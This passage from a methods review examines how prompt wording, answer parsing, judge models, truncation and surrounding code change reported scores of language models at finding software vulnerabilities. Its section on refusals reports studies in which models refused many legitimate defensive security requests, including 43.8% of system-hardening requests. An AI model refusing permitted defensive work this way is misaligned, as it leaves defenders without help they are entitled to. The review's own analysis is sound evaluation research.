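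Shahriar and colleagues interpret these shifts as cognitive bias. They accept that an earlier warning might justify a closer look, but argue that a closer look at safe code would find nothing, so false alarms should not rise. This argument isn't conclusive, because a reviewer who can't tell from the code whether it is safe, but knows that a scanner flagged it, has good reason to lean towards "vulnerable" and will then raise more false alarms too. The scanner's verdict was worthless here because vulnerable and patched code received the same one, but the models couldn't know that. A sentence about the consequences of missed flaws or false alarms is also a legitimate reason to flag more or less code. The invented explanations are better evidence of a real fault.

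The effect makes published scores harder to compare, whether or not it counts as bias. One team might ask a model to "check that this code is secure" and another to "find the security problems", and both would describe their prompt as a plain request for a review. The experiment limited explanations to ten words, which Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge may have constrained the models' reasoning. The gap may be smaller when models can give longer explanations.

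Prompt wording generally had more effect on verdicts about flaws that require following values or conditions through the code than on verdicts about flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice. The prompts about authors had an average effect of 17 points on the first group and 9 on the second. A likely reason is that the models were less sure about the harder flaws, so a small change in wording was enough to change the verdict.

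Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal*, found that results on vulnerability analysis could change when a harmless review request mentioned authorisation or used more security terminology. *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (2026) tested a related task, writing code. The code was less correct and had more security warnings when the prompt put pressure on the model than when it was neutral, although the choice of model had a much larger effect.

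### Edits that should not change the verdict

A tester can also edit the code instead of the instructions, making changes that shouldn't affect whether it is vulnerable, such as renaming variables, inserting blank space or adding a function that the program never uses. A model that follows what the code does should give the same verdict before and after the edits.

Ullah and colleagues made 150 edited programs of this kind. They report that changing names or adding library functions led to wrong answers in 26% of cases for PaLM 2 and 17% for GPT-4. The chat version of PaLM 2 classified the program that overflows on ampersands as vulnerable, then as safe after the researchers added whitespace.

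Other edits were deliberately misleading. Some renamed an unsafe function `non_vulnerable` or added a harmless use of `strcat`, a C function notorious for causing overflows. Another added a call to `escape`, which normally makes text safe to display, where it did not fix the flaw, and Code Llama 34B changed its verdict to safe. Much newer models made a similar mistake with the escaped text in the Responsive Lightbox plugin.

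The prompt also affected how sensitive GPT-4 was to trivial edits. Across 84 programs with such edits, GPT-4 lost no correct answers with the plain question, 12 with the expert review procedure and none with its best prompt containing worked examples. The plain question probably had an advantage because it produced fewer correct answers to lose.

These figures count only answers that went from right to wrong. GPT-4 sometimes gave different verdicts on identical requests, even at temperature zero, so some of the errors might have occurred without any edit. A better test would also rerun the original programs and count changes in both directions.

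### Measuring prompt sensitivity

A tester can measure the effect of wording by writing several prompts for the same task before seeing any results, then running each one several times. The repeated runs help separate the effect of wording from run-to-run variation. To measure wording alone, the prompts should be paraphrases of each other.

The simplest measure of prompt sensitivity is the range between the best and worst prompts' scores. This range grows with the number of prompts, so a range from 17 prompts isn't comparable with one from two. Chance also widens the range. If five prompts are equally good and each measured score has a standard deviation of 3 points, the best and worst scores will still be about 7 points apart on average.

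An estimate of the variance due to wording removes the chance part:

wording variance = variance of the prompts' average scores − (variance between runs / runs per prompt)

Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each prompt gets three runs. Run-to-run variation then adds 9 / 3, or 3, to the variance of the prompts' averages. If that variance is 12, subtracting 3 leaves 9 due to the wording, which is a standard deviation of 3 points.

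Average scores can hide changes in individual verdicts, so the share of verdicts that differ between two prompts is also worth reporting. It needs a similar correction. If a model flags a function with probability p under one prompt and q under another, the two verdicts differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). With p and q both at 0.8, they differ 32% of the time even though the wording has no effect. Subtracting the average rate at which verdicts differ between reruns of the same prompt leaves:

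p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

If a model reports a vulnerability in the same code with probability p under one prompt and q under another, the difference in wording adds (p − q)² to the rate at which independent runs disagree. This added disagreement is zero when the wording has no effect. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.4, a run from each prompt gives different verdicts 58% of the time. Ordinary run-to-run variation accounts for 33 of those percentage points, which is the average disagreement rate between two runs of the same prompt, and the change in wording accounts for the other 25.

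Claude Sonnet 4.6's results in the author test show why the correction matters. The model flagged 12 vulnerable functions only when the code was attributed to a junior developer, and 15 others only when it was attributed to a senior engineer. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing effects that nearly cancel out. The differences could equally be due to chance, since the models ran at temperature 0.2 and rerunning the same prompt might also have changed 27 of the 435 verdicts.

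For GPT-5.2, 5 changes went one way and 23 went the other. A split that uneven would happen about once in 1,000 times if each change were equally likely to go either way. But when Shahriar and colleagues repeated the test three times on a smaller set, they couldn't distinguish this gap from zero, and it changed direction at temperature zero. Most of their other results were much more stable. Repeated measurements of the same gap had a standard deviation of about 3 points, while the gaps averaged about 20 points in size.

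The wording of the prompt can also change how models rank, which matters to anyone choosing between them. Among the five best models that Ullah and colleagues tested, Code Llama 34B came first with the plain question and last with the expert review procedure. Four of the ten possible pairs of models swapped places. The ranking from the plain question was already weak evidence of which model was better, because all five scored between 22 and 29 out of 48. But a reader of a paper that used only that prompt could not have known that the ranking would change with a different one.

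All of these measures use the final answers. Qin and colleagues argue that they miss instability inside the model. Their method hides different combinations of words in a question and records how the model's confidence in the correct answer changes. From this, it calculates an effect I for each combination, such as "lay" and "eggs" together. It then compares the effects under two versions of the prompt:

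relative change = |I₁ − I₂| / ((|I₁| + |I₂|) / 2)

The relative change is 0 if the effect stays the same and 2 if it changes sign. In the question about animals, the effect of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, a relative change of 0.03. The effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together went from 0.52 to −0.06, a relative change of 2. Many effects changed substantially even when the answer stayed the same.

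Across 50 open models, sensitivity by this measure was lower in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. Worked examples in the prompt also reduced it. The method would be hard to apply to vulnerability detection because the number of combinations doubles with each additional word. A ten-word question has 1,024, and a typical function has far too many to test. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, and it can detect internal changes that never affect a verdict, which may not matter to a developer.

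### Choosing the best prompt

Researchers often try several prompts and report the one with the highest score. If they choose the prompt using the same cases as for the final result, the reported score will be too high on average, because the winning prompt probably scored highest partly by chance.

If all the prompts are equally good and each measured score has an independent chance error with standard deviation s, the best score will exceed the true one by an average of 0.56s with two prompts, 1.16s with five and 1.79s with 17. If s is 4 points, reporting the best of 17 scores will overstate the model's ability by about 7 points on average. In practice, prompts tested on the same flaws share part of their error, and only the part that differs between them inflates the result.

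Choosing the best prompt after testing inflates scores most when there are few cases. Ullah and colleagues also reported results for eight types of flaw, with six programs for each type. They chose each model's best prompt for each type from groups of three to five templates, using the same six programs. A model that guessed at random would get at least five of six right 11% of the time with any one prompt, and 44% of the time with the best of five if the guesses were independent. A good result on one type of flaw is therefore weak evidence that the model can detect that type.

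The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of cases and report the score on another, preferably from different projects. Ullah and colleagues partly did this when they chose each model's best prompts on the 48 short programs and then tested them on 15 real CVEs. Worked examples clearly helped on the short programs but not on the real code. Luck in the choice of prompt may have contributed to this difference. But the benefit on the short programs appeared in almost all the models, so the more likely explanation is that the real code was much harder and less like the examples.

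It is less clear whether a comparison should use one common prompt or a separate one for each model. A common prompt is simple and leaves less room for favouritism, but it may suit one model better than another. The recommended formatting can also differ between models. OpenAI recommended triple quotation marks around the code for GPT models at the time, while Google recommended labels such as "Code" for PaLM 2. Ullah and colleagues allowed for both.

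Results come closer to what a skilled user could achieve when each model has its own prompt. The comparison is fair only if testers try the same number of prompts for every model, using cases that don't count toward the final score. If a team spends weeks tuning the prompt for its own system and runs competitors with a default prompt, the result partly reflects the extra tuning.

For most published comparisons, testing every model on the same small set of prompts seems the better choice. Running five paraphrases twice each takes as many scans as running one prompt ten times, and it also shows whether the ranking depends on the wording. The team can then report each model's average and worst scores across the set. A company choosing a scanner for its own code has more reason to tune a prompt for each candidate, because it will use the winner with that prompt.

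## How reading and scoring the answers adds variation

A new prompt can change the form of a model's answers as well as their content, and a program that reads one form correctly may misread another. Two prompts can then get different scores even though the model reached the same verdicts with both. Researchers who save the answers can check for this by rescoring them under a different rule.

### From text to verdict

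Most tests require the verdict in a fixed form and use a short program to extract it. The detector in *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026), for example, labels code vulnerable if its reviewer answers yes, or if most of its "expert" models each report a vulnerability with at least one CWE number. An expert that correctly describes a buffer overflow but leaves out the number does not count towards that majority.

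Ullah and colleagues instead had GPT-4 read the answers, reduce each one to "yes", "no" or "n/a", and summarise the reason in 100 words. A second model can handle more ways of phrasing a verdict, but it can also make mistakes, and its output may vary between runs.

Some answers contain no verdict for either method to find. The model may ask for the code of a helper function, argue both sides, or reach the length limit before its conclusion. How often this happens depends on the prompt and the model. In their comparison of retrieval systems, Kaniewski and colleagues reported a result only if at least 95% of the function pairs gave readable predictions. VulTriage, whose developers had reported a pairwise accuracy of 0.34 with GPT-4o, met this threshold with only 5 of 22 open models, while two other systems met it with all 22. Kaniewski and colleagues had made the answer-reading programs more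 tolerant where necessary, so small formatting errors probably don't explain the difference.

### Ten unreadable answers

Suppose a model judges 50 vulnerable and 50 patched functions, and two of its answers about vulnerable functions and eight about patched ones are unreadable. In the other 90 answers, it flags 30 vulnerable functions and misses 18, and it clears 24 patched functions and wrongly flags 18.

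| Treatment of the ten answers | Correct answers | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 54 of 90 | 60% | 0.63 |
| Counted as wrong | 54 of 100 | 54% | 0.57 |
| Read as "not vulnerable" | 62 of 100 | 62% | 0.61 |

A second model with 57 correct answers and no unreadable ones would score higher than this model if unreadable answers count as wrong, and lower under either of the other rules. Treating unreadable answers as "not vulnerable" gives this model its highest accuracy only because most of them concerned patched code. If eight of the ten had concerned vulnerable functions, its accuracy under that rule would be 56%.

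*From Lab to Reality* (2025) sets out the first two rules as "valid-only" and "conservative" policies and recommends reporting both. For accuracy, they have a simple relation:

conservative accuracy = valid-only accuracy × share of answers that are readable

A large gap between the two scores therefore means that the model is losing points because of formatting, not just judgement. The gap is small under Kaniewski and colleagues' threshold, since a pairwise accuracy of 0.20 on the readable pairs could fall no lower than 0.19. Without such a threshold, unreadable answers affect pairwise scores especially strongly, because one unreadable answer spoils a whole pair. The ten unreadable answers in the example could affect as many as ten of the 50 pairs.

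Dropping unreadable answers makes sense if the functions they concern are no harder than the rest, which is doubtful when the answer is a request for more code. Counting them as "not vulnerable" is closer to practice, because a developer who gets no warning will probably leave the code alone. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) treats uncertain verdicts this way. One agent lists suspicious statements in a function, and a second confirms each one, rules it out or marks it uncertain. The function counts as vulnerable only if the second agent confirms at least one statement.

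### Unclear answers under three prompts

Zibaeirad and Vieira (2025), in *Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection*, counted unclear answers from ten open models on 593 vulnerabilities and their patches. Their chain-of-thought prompt lists six steps of analysis. With the "Think" prompt, the model gives its reasoning in labelled sections. The "Think & Verify" prompt adds a second pass in which the model checks its conclusion and states its confidence.

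The unclear answers and published accuracies in the table are averages over the models. The last column is the published accuracy divided by the share of clear answers, which gives an estimate of accuracy on the clear answers alone.

| Prompt | Task | Unclear answers, of 593 | Published accuracy | Estimated accuracy on clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Detect the flaw | 120.3 | 45% | 56% |
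| Think | Detect the flaw | 95.5 | 55% | 66% |
| Think & Verify | Detect the flaw | 50.6 | 58% | 63% |
| Chain of thought | Verify the patch | 120.9 | 55% | 69% |
| Think | Verify the patch | 109.2 | 52% | 63% |
| Think & Verify | Verify the patch | 57.3 | 58% | 64% |

Think & Verify has the highest published accuracy on both tasks, but it doesn't have the highest estimated accuracy on either. Much of its advantage seems to come from getting the models to give a clear answer. Gemma 2 is an extreme case, with 190 unclear answers on the detection task under Think and one under Think & Verify.

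The estimate is rough. It assumes that unclear answers counted as wrong, but for Gemma 2 under Think, the published accuracy and the share of unclear answers add up to 101%, so the assumption can't hold exactly for every model. The "unclear" label also combines uncertainty and requests for more context with failures to follow the format. A better parser could recover some of the answers that failed to follow the format, but it couldn't extract a verdict from an answer like "I need to see the caller".

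### Refusals

A refusal differs from other missing answers because the model may be able to do the task. In Yang and colleagues' penetration-testing benchmark, models refused 6 of 648 requests to write or revise exploits and none in the stages that involved only looking for weaknesses. Yang and colleagues reran the six requests and did not count the refusals as failures of ability. With so few refusals, this choice can hardly have affected the scores.

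Refusals can be much more common when the request resembles an attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 examples from a US collegiate cyber defence competition. Models refused requests containing security keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system. They also refused more often when told that the user had authorisation.

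In a vulnerability test, a prompt with more security terms could lower the detection rate by causing more refusals, without affecting the model's ability to recognise flaws. If a scorer counts each refusal as "not vulnerable", a model that refuses every request still gets a balanced accuracy of 50%. If the tester instead repeats the request until the model answers, the score measures what the model can do, but a user who asks once may get no answer.

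### Is prompt sensitivity a scoring error?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six general benchmarks, with twelve paraphrased prompt templates for each. Where possible, they scored the answers both by the usual fixed rules and with a judge, a second language model that decides whether an answer means the same as the correct one.

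On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the fixed rule, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent, as the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

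This improvement probably doesn't carry over to vulnerability tests, which normally score what the model writes. The fixed rule for multiple-choice questions instead compared the probabilities that Gemma assigned to the answer options. The results on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, are a closer guide because the fixed rule there scored the written answer. It recognised different ways of writing the same formula, and its ranking was about as stable as the judge's. A "yes" or "no" is easier to parse than a formula, so a careful parser should be enough for simple verdicts.

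Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. One model's answers were all correct or all incorrect on 73% of the questions, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. As with repeated runs, answers seem to change more often when the questions are hard for the model.

None of the six benchmarks involved vulnerabilities, but Zibaeirad and Vieira's counts suggest that part of the argument applies to finding them too. But the argument can't easily explain the results of the reassuring and alarming prompts in the previous section. The prompts about consequences moved the share of flagged code in the same direction for all eight models, and misread answers would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Those prompts also differed in meaning, while Hua and colleagues tested only paraphrases.

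### Matching a report to the known flaw

An agent's report may contain dozens of findings, so someone has to decide whether one of them is the known flaw. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, two researchers checked the reports on WordPress plugins by searching for keywords such as file names and the type of flaw, and they disagreed in fewer than five cases. A keyword search could still miss a correct finding if the agent described it in unusual words.

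In one test, a model did the matching almost as well as people. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge model agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50 findings and wrongly rejected the other two. The researchers also checked every finding the judge accepted in the full evaluation and found that it had wrongly accepted one. This judge therefore probably made the detectors look slightly worse than they were.

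Other tests match by location, which is easier to automate. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) gives an agent a type of weakness and scores the files it names against a list derived from the fix. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) also compares files. About a quarter of its tool's findings matched no labelled file, partly because the labels were incomplete. Matching by file can also give credit for a different flaw in the right file. *VulnGym* (2026) is more precise. It labels the lines where the attacker's input enters and where the unsafe operation happens, and how the two connect.

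Scoring by line number can go wrong when the answer key is based on the fix, because a fix often changes different lines from those that cause the harm, as in the feh bug. Pinzger and colleagues identified the exploitable statements in 200 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul and checked the results by hand. In 113 of the functions, the fix changed none of these statements, often because it only added a check above them.

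### Type, location or explanation

In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) scored 400 answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three ways. The last two counts in the table were calculated from their percentages.

| What earns credit | Answers with credit |
|---|---|
| A correct "vulnerable" verdict | 138 |
| That verdict with the right CWE type | 16 |
| That verdict with the right root cause | 15 |
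| That verdict with both | 7 |

Almost the same number of answers pass when scored by type as when scored by explanation, but only seven pass both ways. Nine answers named the right type but explained it wrongly, and eight explained the flaw correctly but named a different type. Some tests accept related types to avoid rejecting correct explanations like those eight. *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture*, for instance, treats CWE-121, CWE-122 and CWE-787 as equivalent. Even with that grouping, a model that labelled the feh bug CWE-190 (integer overflow) would be marked wrong if the key said CWE-787.

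Requiring the exact location of a flaw is a stricter test than requiring a correct explanation. Pinzger and colleagues had a judge compare each explanation with the verified cause of the flaw. When a model confirmed the right statement, the judge accepted its explanation 94% to 99% of the time. For each configuration, the judge also accepted 30 to 84 explanations that named the right cause but pointed to a different line.

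How the scoring treats patched code makes an even larger difference. The table shows the share of 200 pairs that count as correct under each of the three rules that Pinzger and colleagues apply to the same outputs.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict, location and explanation | Explanation, with unrelated alarms on patched code forgiven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, highest effort tested | 42.0% | 36.5% | 75.5% |
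| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 29.5% | 21.0% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0% | 22.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 23.5% | 17.5% | 27.0% |

The last column follows the lenient mode of Li and colleagues, described in the first section. This mode raises DeepSeek's score considerably because DeepSeek flagged both versions in 108 of the 200 pairs. DeepSeek is 15 points ahead of Sonnet under the lenient rule and one point behind when location and explanation both count, although a one-point gap in a single run could easily be chance. *DREA* (2026) uses the opposite rule and counts an alarm about any other flaw in patched code as a false positive. Neither rule is fully satisfactory without a separate check of whether the other reported flaw is real.

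The best evidence on explanations comes from Lu and colleagues, who tested ten models on 114 CVEs and their patches. In one example, a function uses `strncpy` to copy text and reads past the end of the source. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labeled the function vulnerable. But it attributed the flaw to a later call to `sprintf` and described the use of `strncpy` as "good practice", so a developer who followed its report would repair the wrong line.

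Lu and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge the models' explanations. It rejects an explanation that gives a different cause, names the wrong variable, function or check, or is too general, but it doesn't require an exact line number. Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) had a wrong explanation. Telling the models which type of flaw to look for reduced that share from 34.6% to 26.1%. For leading models such as Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1, F1 was around 60% to 65% for verdicts alone but 29% to 50% when the explanation also had to be right.

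### How far judges agree

These results depend on GPT-5's decisions as the judge. Lu and colleagues checked 400 of those decisions by hand and found that 9% of the rejections and 1.5% of the acceptances were wrong. If the same error rates apply to the correct verdicts, the share of them with a wrong explanation would fall from 30.3% to about 28.6%, which hardly changes the conclusion.

A weaker judge can distort the score much more. Li, Yu and Wang read 400 answers themselves to check three judges. GPT-OSS-120B made one mistake and GPT-OSS-20B made five, but GPT-4.1 mini wrongly accepted 59 answers, most of which named a similar type of flaw and explained it badly. In a sample with 15 correct explanations, like the one in the table above, 59 false acceptances would raise the score from about 4% to 18.5%.

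Researchers without a human check often compare judges with each other. Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Pinzger and colleagues' two judges, Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 0.93 to 0.95. Their task was easy in one respect, because each received the known cause of the flaw and only had to check whether the explanation matched it. High agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right, since both may accept the same plausible mistake.

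Agreement was much lower when Kaniewski and colleagues had three models rate summaries of code from 1 to 5 for qualities such as faithfulness and clarity. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any number of judges and treats a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The judges' agreement on summaries from the system Vul-RAG, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.16 to 0.38, depending on which quality they were scoring. An alpha of 0.16 means that their scores for the same summary disagreed 84% as much as scores paired at random. For another system, LLM4Vuln, alpha ranged from 0.28 to 0.63.

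Alpha was low for Vul-RAG partly because its scores varied little. On four of the five qualities, the judges' scores were closer together for Vul-RAG than for LLM4Vuln, typically less than a point apart. But most of Vul-RAG's average scores were near 4 or above, so even scores paired at random would not differ much, and small disagreements lower alpha a lot.

The choice of judge still affected the scores themselves. One judge gave Vul-RAG's summaries an average of 3.40 for how useful they would be in a search, and another gave them 4.39. Two teams with equally good summaries could therefore publish scores about a point apart because they used different judges.

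## How missing or surplus code changes the result

Two tests of the same flaw can also give the model different amounts of code. Some tests cut off the end of a long function or leave out the helpers it calls. Others surround the function with thousands of unrelated lines. Either can change the model's verdict, even when the instructions and scoring stay the same.

### A function that loses its end

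The database program PostgreSQL has a function, `hstore_from_arrays`, that joins a list of keys and a list of values into pairs. It calculates how much memory it needs by multiplying the number of keys by the size of one pair. On a 32-bit machine, the result can be too large for its number type and wrap round, as `len` did in feh, so the function gets too little memory for the pairs. Evertz and colleagues use this flaw, CVE-2014-2669, to illustrate truncation, because the line with the multiplication starts at token 692 and many models built for vulnerability detection accept only 512 tokens.

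The test software keeps only the first 512 tokens of the function. That portion includes checks that the two lists have the right type and matching lengths. The multiplication comes after the cutoff, so the model can only guess from the opening lines whether the function is vulnerable.

The patched version is also cut off after 512 tokens. If the fix changes nothing before that point, the model receives the same text twice, labeled "vulnerable" the first time and "safe" the second. Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, found this problem in 1,473 of PrimeVul's 5,480 pairs, or 27%. One of their examples is a memory leak in the Linux kernel whose fix lies entirely after the cutoff.

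A trained classifier gives identical inputs the same verdict, so it gets one version of each such pair right and the other wrong. Across the 5,480 pairs, an otherwise perfect detector could reach at most 87% accuracy and 73% pairwise accuracy. The contradictory pairs also harm training. When the same text appears equally often with each label, a model minimises its error by learning to give that code a 50% probability of being vulnerable.

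### How many functions are too long

Evertz and colleagues used the tokenizer of CodeT5, a small code model, to measure the length in tokens of the vulnerable functions in PrimeVul and two other collections of C and C++ code.

| Collection | Vulnerable functions | Over 512 tokens | Over 1,024 tokens | Over 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 12,460 | 41.7% | 21.2% | 7.9% |
| DiverseVul | 18,945 | 51.8% | 30.8% | 14.5% |
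| PrimeVul | 6,004 | 64.9% | 43.2% | 22.6% |

Eight of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection in their survey used at least one model limited to 512 tokens or fewer.

Cutting code from a function doesn't necessarily remove the flaw. In PrimeVul, 65% of vulnerable functions exceed 512 tokens, but 27% of pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions become identical when cut to that length. This suggests that the cut removes every line of the fix in about two fifths of the functions over the limit. The estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different studies, which counted slightly different sets of functions and may have split them into tokens differently. In the other three fifths, at least one changed line remains, but the code needed to understand it may be missing.

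Tests that don't pair each vulnerable function with its patched version can hide the problem. Li, Qi and colleagues trained PDBERT, a small model with a 512-token window, on 10,862 labelled functions and then tested it on functions from more recent fixes. It reached a balanced accuracy of 71%, while GPT-4o Mini, which had a 128,000-token window but no such training, reached 63% at best. Only 646 of the 25,536 functions in that test were vulnerable, so very few of the safe ones can have been patched versions of them. A model can do fairly well on such a set without seeing the faulty line, by learning what risky functions tend to look like, but that knowledge is of little use for telling a function from its own patched version.

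### Doubling the window

Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2025), in *Data and Context Matter*, tested the effect of window size directly. They trained UniXcoder, a small model for code, with windows of 512 and 1,024 tokens and tested both versions on BigVul, an older collection of C and C++ functions. The table also includes their result for CodeBERT, which can't take more than 512 tokens.

| Model | Window | Precision | Recall | F1 |
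|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder-Base | 512 | 84.3% | 85.0% | 84.7% |
| UniXcoder-Base | 1,024 | 97.3% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| UniXcoder-Base-Nine | 512 | 87.9% | 89.7% | 88.8% |
| UniXcoder-Base-Nine | 1,024 | 96.7% | 92.8% | 94.7% |
| CodeBERT | 512 | 97% | 86% | 91% |

Safdar and colleagues conclude that many real vulnerabilities extend over more than 512 tokens. That is surely true, but it may not explain the whole gain from the longer window. If the main problem were flaws hidden beyond the cutoff, the longer window should raise recall more than precision. Yet UniXcoder-Base gained 13 points in precision and only 6 in recall. CodeBERT also beat both versions of UniXcoder at 512 tokens, so something other than truncation must have lowered UniXcoder's scores.

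Safdar and colleagues cite a manual check that found only about 25% of BigVul's labels correct, and more than a tenth of the dataset's samples are duplicates. A model that agrees with such labels 94% of the time has probably learned patterns in the dataset that have little to do with security, and a longer window could help it learn those too. Safdar and colleagues report one score for each configuration, so it is also unclear how much the results would change if they trained the models again.

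Li, Qi and colleagues kept the 512-token window but chose more carefully what to put in it. Their program marks the lines that call other functions, use arrays or pointers, or do arithmetic, then follows the flow of data and control forwards and backwards from those lines until it has collected 512 tokens. This technique, called slicing, improved the small models' results by 4% on average, which Li, Qi and colleagues attribute to fewer contradictory labels in training. But they also sliced the test functions, so part of the gain may come from the models seeing more of the relevant code during testing.

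All these models are small or old by current standards. UniXcoder-Base and CodeBERT have 125 million parameters each. GPT-5 Mini, released in 2025, has a context window of 400,000 tokens, enough for about 250 functions of the average length in the dataset that includes the feh bug. Truncation is no longer a serious problem for anyone testing a current model on single functions, but it still is for teams that train small models because they are cheap to run, and for anyone who wants to put a whole project into one prompt.

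### When the whole function is not enough

A function can fit easily in the prompt and still be impossible to judge on its own. GPT-4o's false alarm about `erealloc` in feh occurred when the model was given a complete function without its helper. It flagged a possible null pointer error, and Li, Qi and colleagues similarly note that whether a pointer can be null often depends on code in other functions.

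Li and colleagues, whose dataset includes the feh bug, tried to measure how much such gaps matter. They tested 13 models on 400 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. When given only the function, most models had an accuracy between 50% and 55%, barely better than guessing. In the full version of the test, which supplied the surrounding code, DeepSeek-R1 reached 67%. It judged both functions in a pair correctly 37% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

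To collect the surrounding code, they started from the function and followed its calls two levels down. They added the macros, type declarations and global variables that this code used, and left out standard library functions, which a model should already have learned. Then they sliced the result to keep only the code relevant to the known flaw.

The procedure includes the functions that the code calls but leaves out its callers, which often determine whether an input is safe. In feh, for example, only the calling code can show whether a message might be shorter than 12 characters. To address this, Li and colleagues mark the parameters unrelated to the known flaw and tell the model to ignore them. This prevents some false alarms, but only someone who already knows the flaw can write that instruction.

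The gain from about 50% to 67% therefore can't all be credited to the extra code, because the prompt also names the type of flaw and marks the relevant lines, and the scoring is different. In the test without context, any alarm about a patched function counts as an error. In the strict version of the full test, if a model reports an unrelated issue in a patched function, the researchers tell it to ignore that issue and look again, up to four times. It loses the point only if it ends up reporting the flaw that the patch fixed. Li and colleagues also ran an intermediate version with the extra code and the ordinary scoring, but they base their conclusions on the other two tests.

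More code would not have prevented many of the remaining errors. In 37 reviewed cases, one of two DeepSeek models correctly cleared a patched function and the other wrongly flagged it. The model that was wrong overlooked the patch in 8 cases and, in the other 29, noticed it but mistakenly judged it inadequate.

The added code also disrupted the smallest reasoning model tested, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In 32% of cases, the model either repeated itself until it ran out of space or ignored the required answer format. The prompts in these failed cases were on average more than twice as long as the others. Li and colleagues left the model out of their main comparison.

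### Code that only distracts

In *Trace Gadgets*, Mächtle, Loose and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of surplus code with a non-security task. They gave a model a short function and an input and asked what the function would return, then added more and more unrelated functions to the prompt. The functions never called each other, so the correct answer stayed the same. The researchers shuffled the functions' order, gave them random names, and repeated the test with 100 different target functions for each model.

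The success rate of Phi-4, a small open model, fell from over 70%, the highest of the seven models, to around 10%. The results of Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o barely fell. Success rates generally dropped much more for the smaller models than for the larger ones.

The two commercial models' good results may not carry over to finding vulnerabilities. The question named the function to look at, so the models only had to ignore the rest. A search for vulnerabilities has to cover every function, because none can be ruled out by name.

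In one version of their vulnerability-detection prompt, Li, Qi and colleagues added a second copy of the function after the original, marked up to show its grammatical structure. The statement `c=a+b;` became six lines of tags. The second copy made the prompt much longer without adding any facts about the code. GPT-4's balanced accuracy fell from 60% to 50%, and GPT-4o Mini's from 59% to 53%.

DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 33 billion parameters, fell from 56% to 34% when extra text was added. A model that always gives the same verdict scores 50%, so distraction alone probably doesn't explain a score of 34%. The model may have stopped answering in a readable format, in which case part of the fall comes from how answers were scored. Adding a plain-language description of how data moves between variables instead raised its score to 61%, although a careful reader could have worked out the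 same information from the code. The effect of extra text therefore depends on its content as well as its length.

### Where the flaw is in the file

In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025) found that the models they tested missed security flaws near the end of a file, which they call being "lost in the end". Earlier research had found that language models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long text.

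Researchers in one study collected 794 files with a known vulnerability and the patched version of each, 1,588 files in all. The flaws were cross-site scripting, SQL injection and path traversal, all common in web software. The researchers asked six models, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, whether each file contained a flaw of the relevant type and which line was at fault. A detection counted only if the model named a line that the fix had changed. For all three types, the models were less likely to find a flaw when the file was longer or the flaw was further from the start.

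File length could explain that result, because a flaw can only be far from the start if the file is long, and a long file offers more wrong lines to choose from. So Sovrano and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they moved the same flaw around. They took five vulnerabilities of each type and put the faulty code for each into a block of about 500 characters. They then built files of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 25,000 characters, with the block at every possible position in steps of 500, and filled the rest with code from the same file or project. This gave 530 files for each type of flaw, and they ran the test five times.

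Detection again became less likely as the flaw moved closer to the end of the file, and position mattered more than file size. In files of the two larger sizes, the models' wrong guesses were concentrated in the first 6,000 characters, which make up 24% of a 25,000-character file. Truncation did not cause any of this, because 25,000 characters is about 5% of what GPT-4 Turbo could take in.

Sovrano and colleagues suggest that the models learned a habit from real code, where most known flaws are in the first 10,000 characters of a file. The answer format could also be responsible, because the prompt asked for a single faulty line. A model that works through the file from the top may settle for the first line that looks suspicious, and a flaw later in the file has more such lines before it. If so, the effect would be weaker in a test that lets the model list everything it finds.

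Moving the same flaw to different positions is a much better design than comparing different files. But the 530 files contain only five distinct flaws of each type, so they are better evidence that position can matter than of how much it matters for a typical flaw. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and a flaw's position in a long file may affect newer models less.

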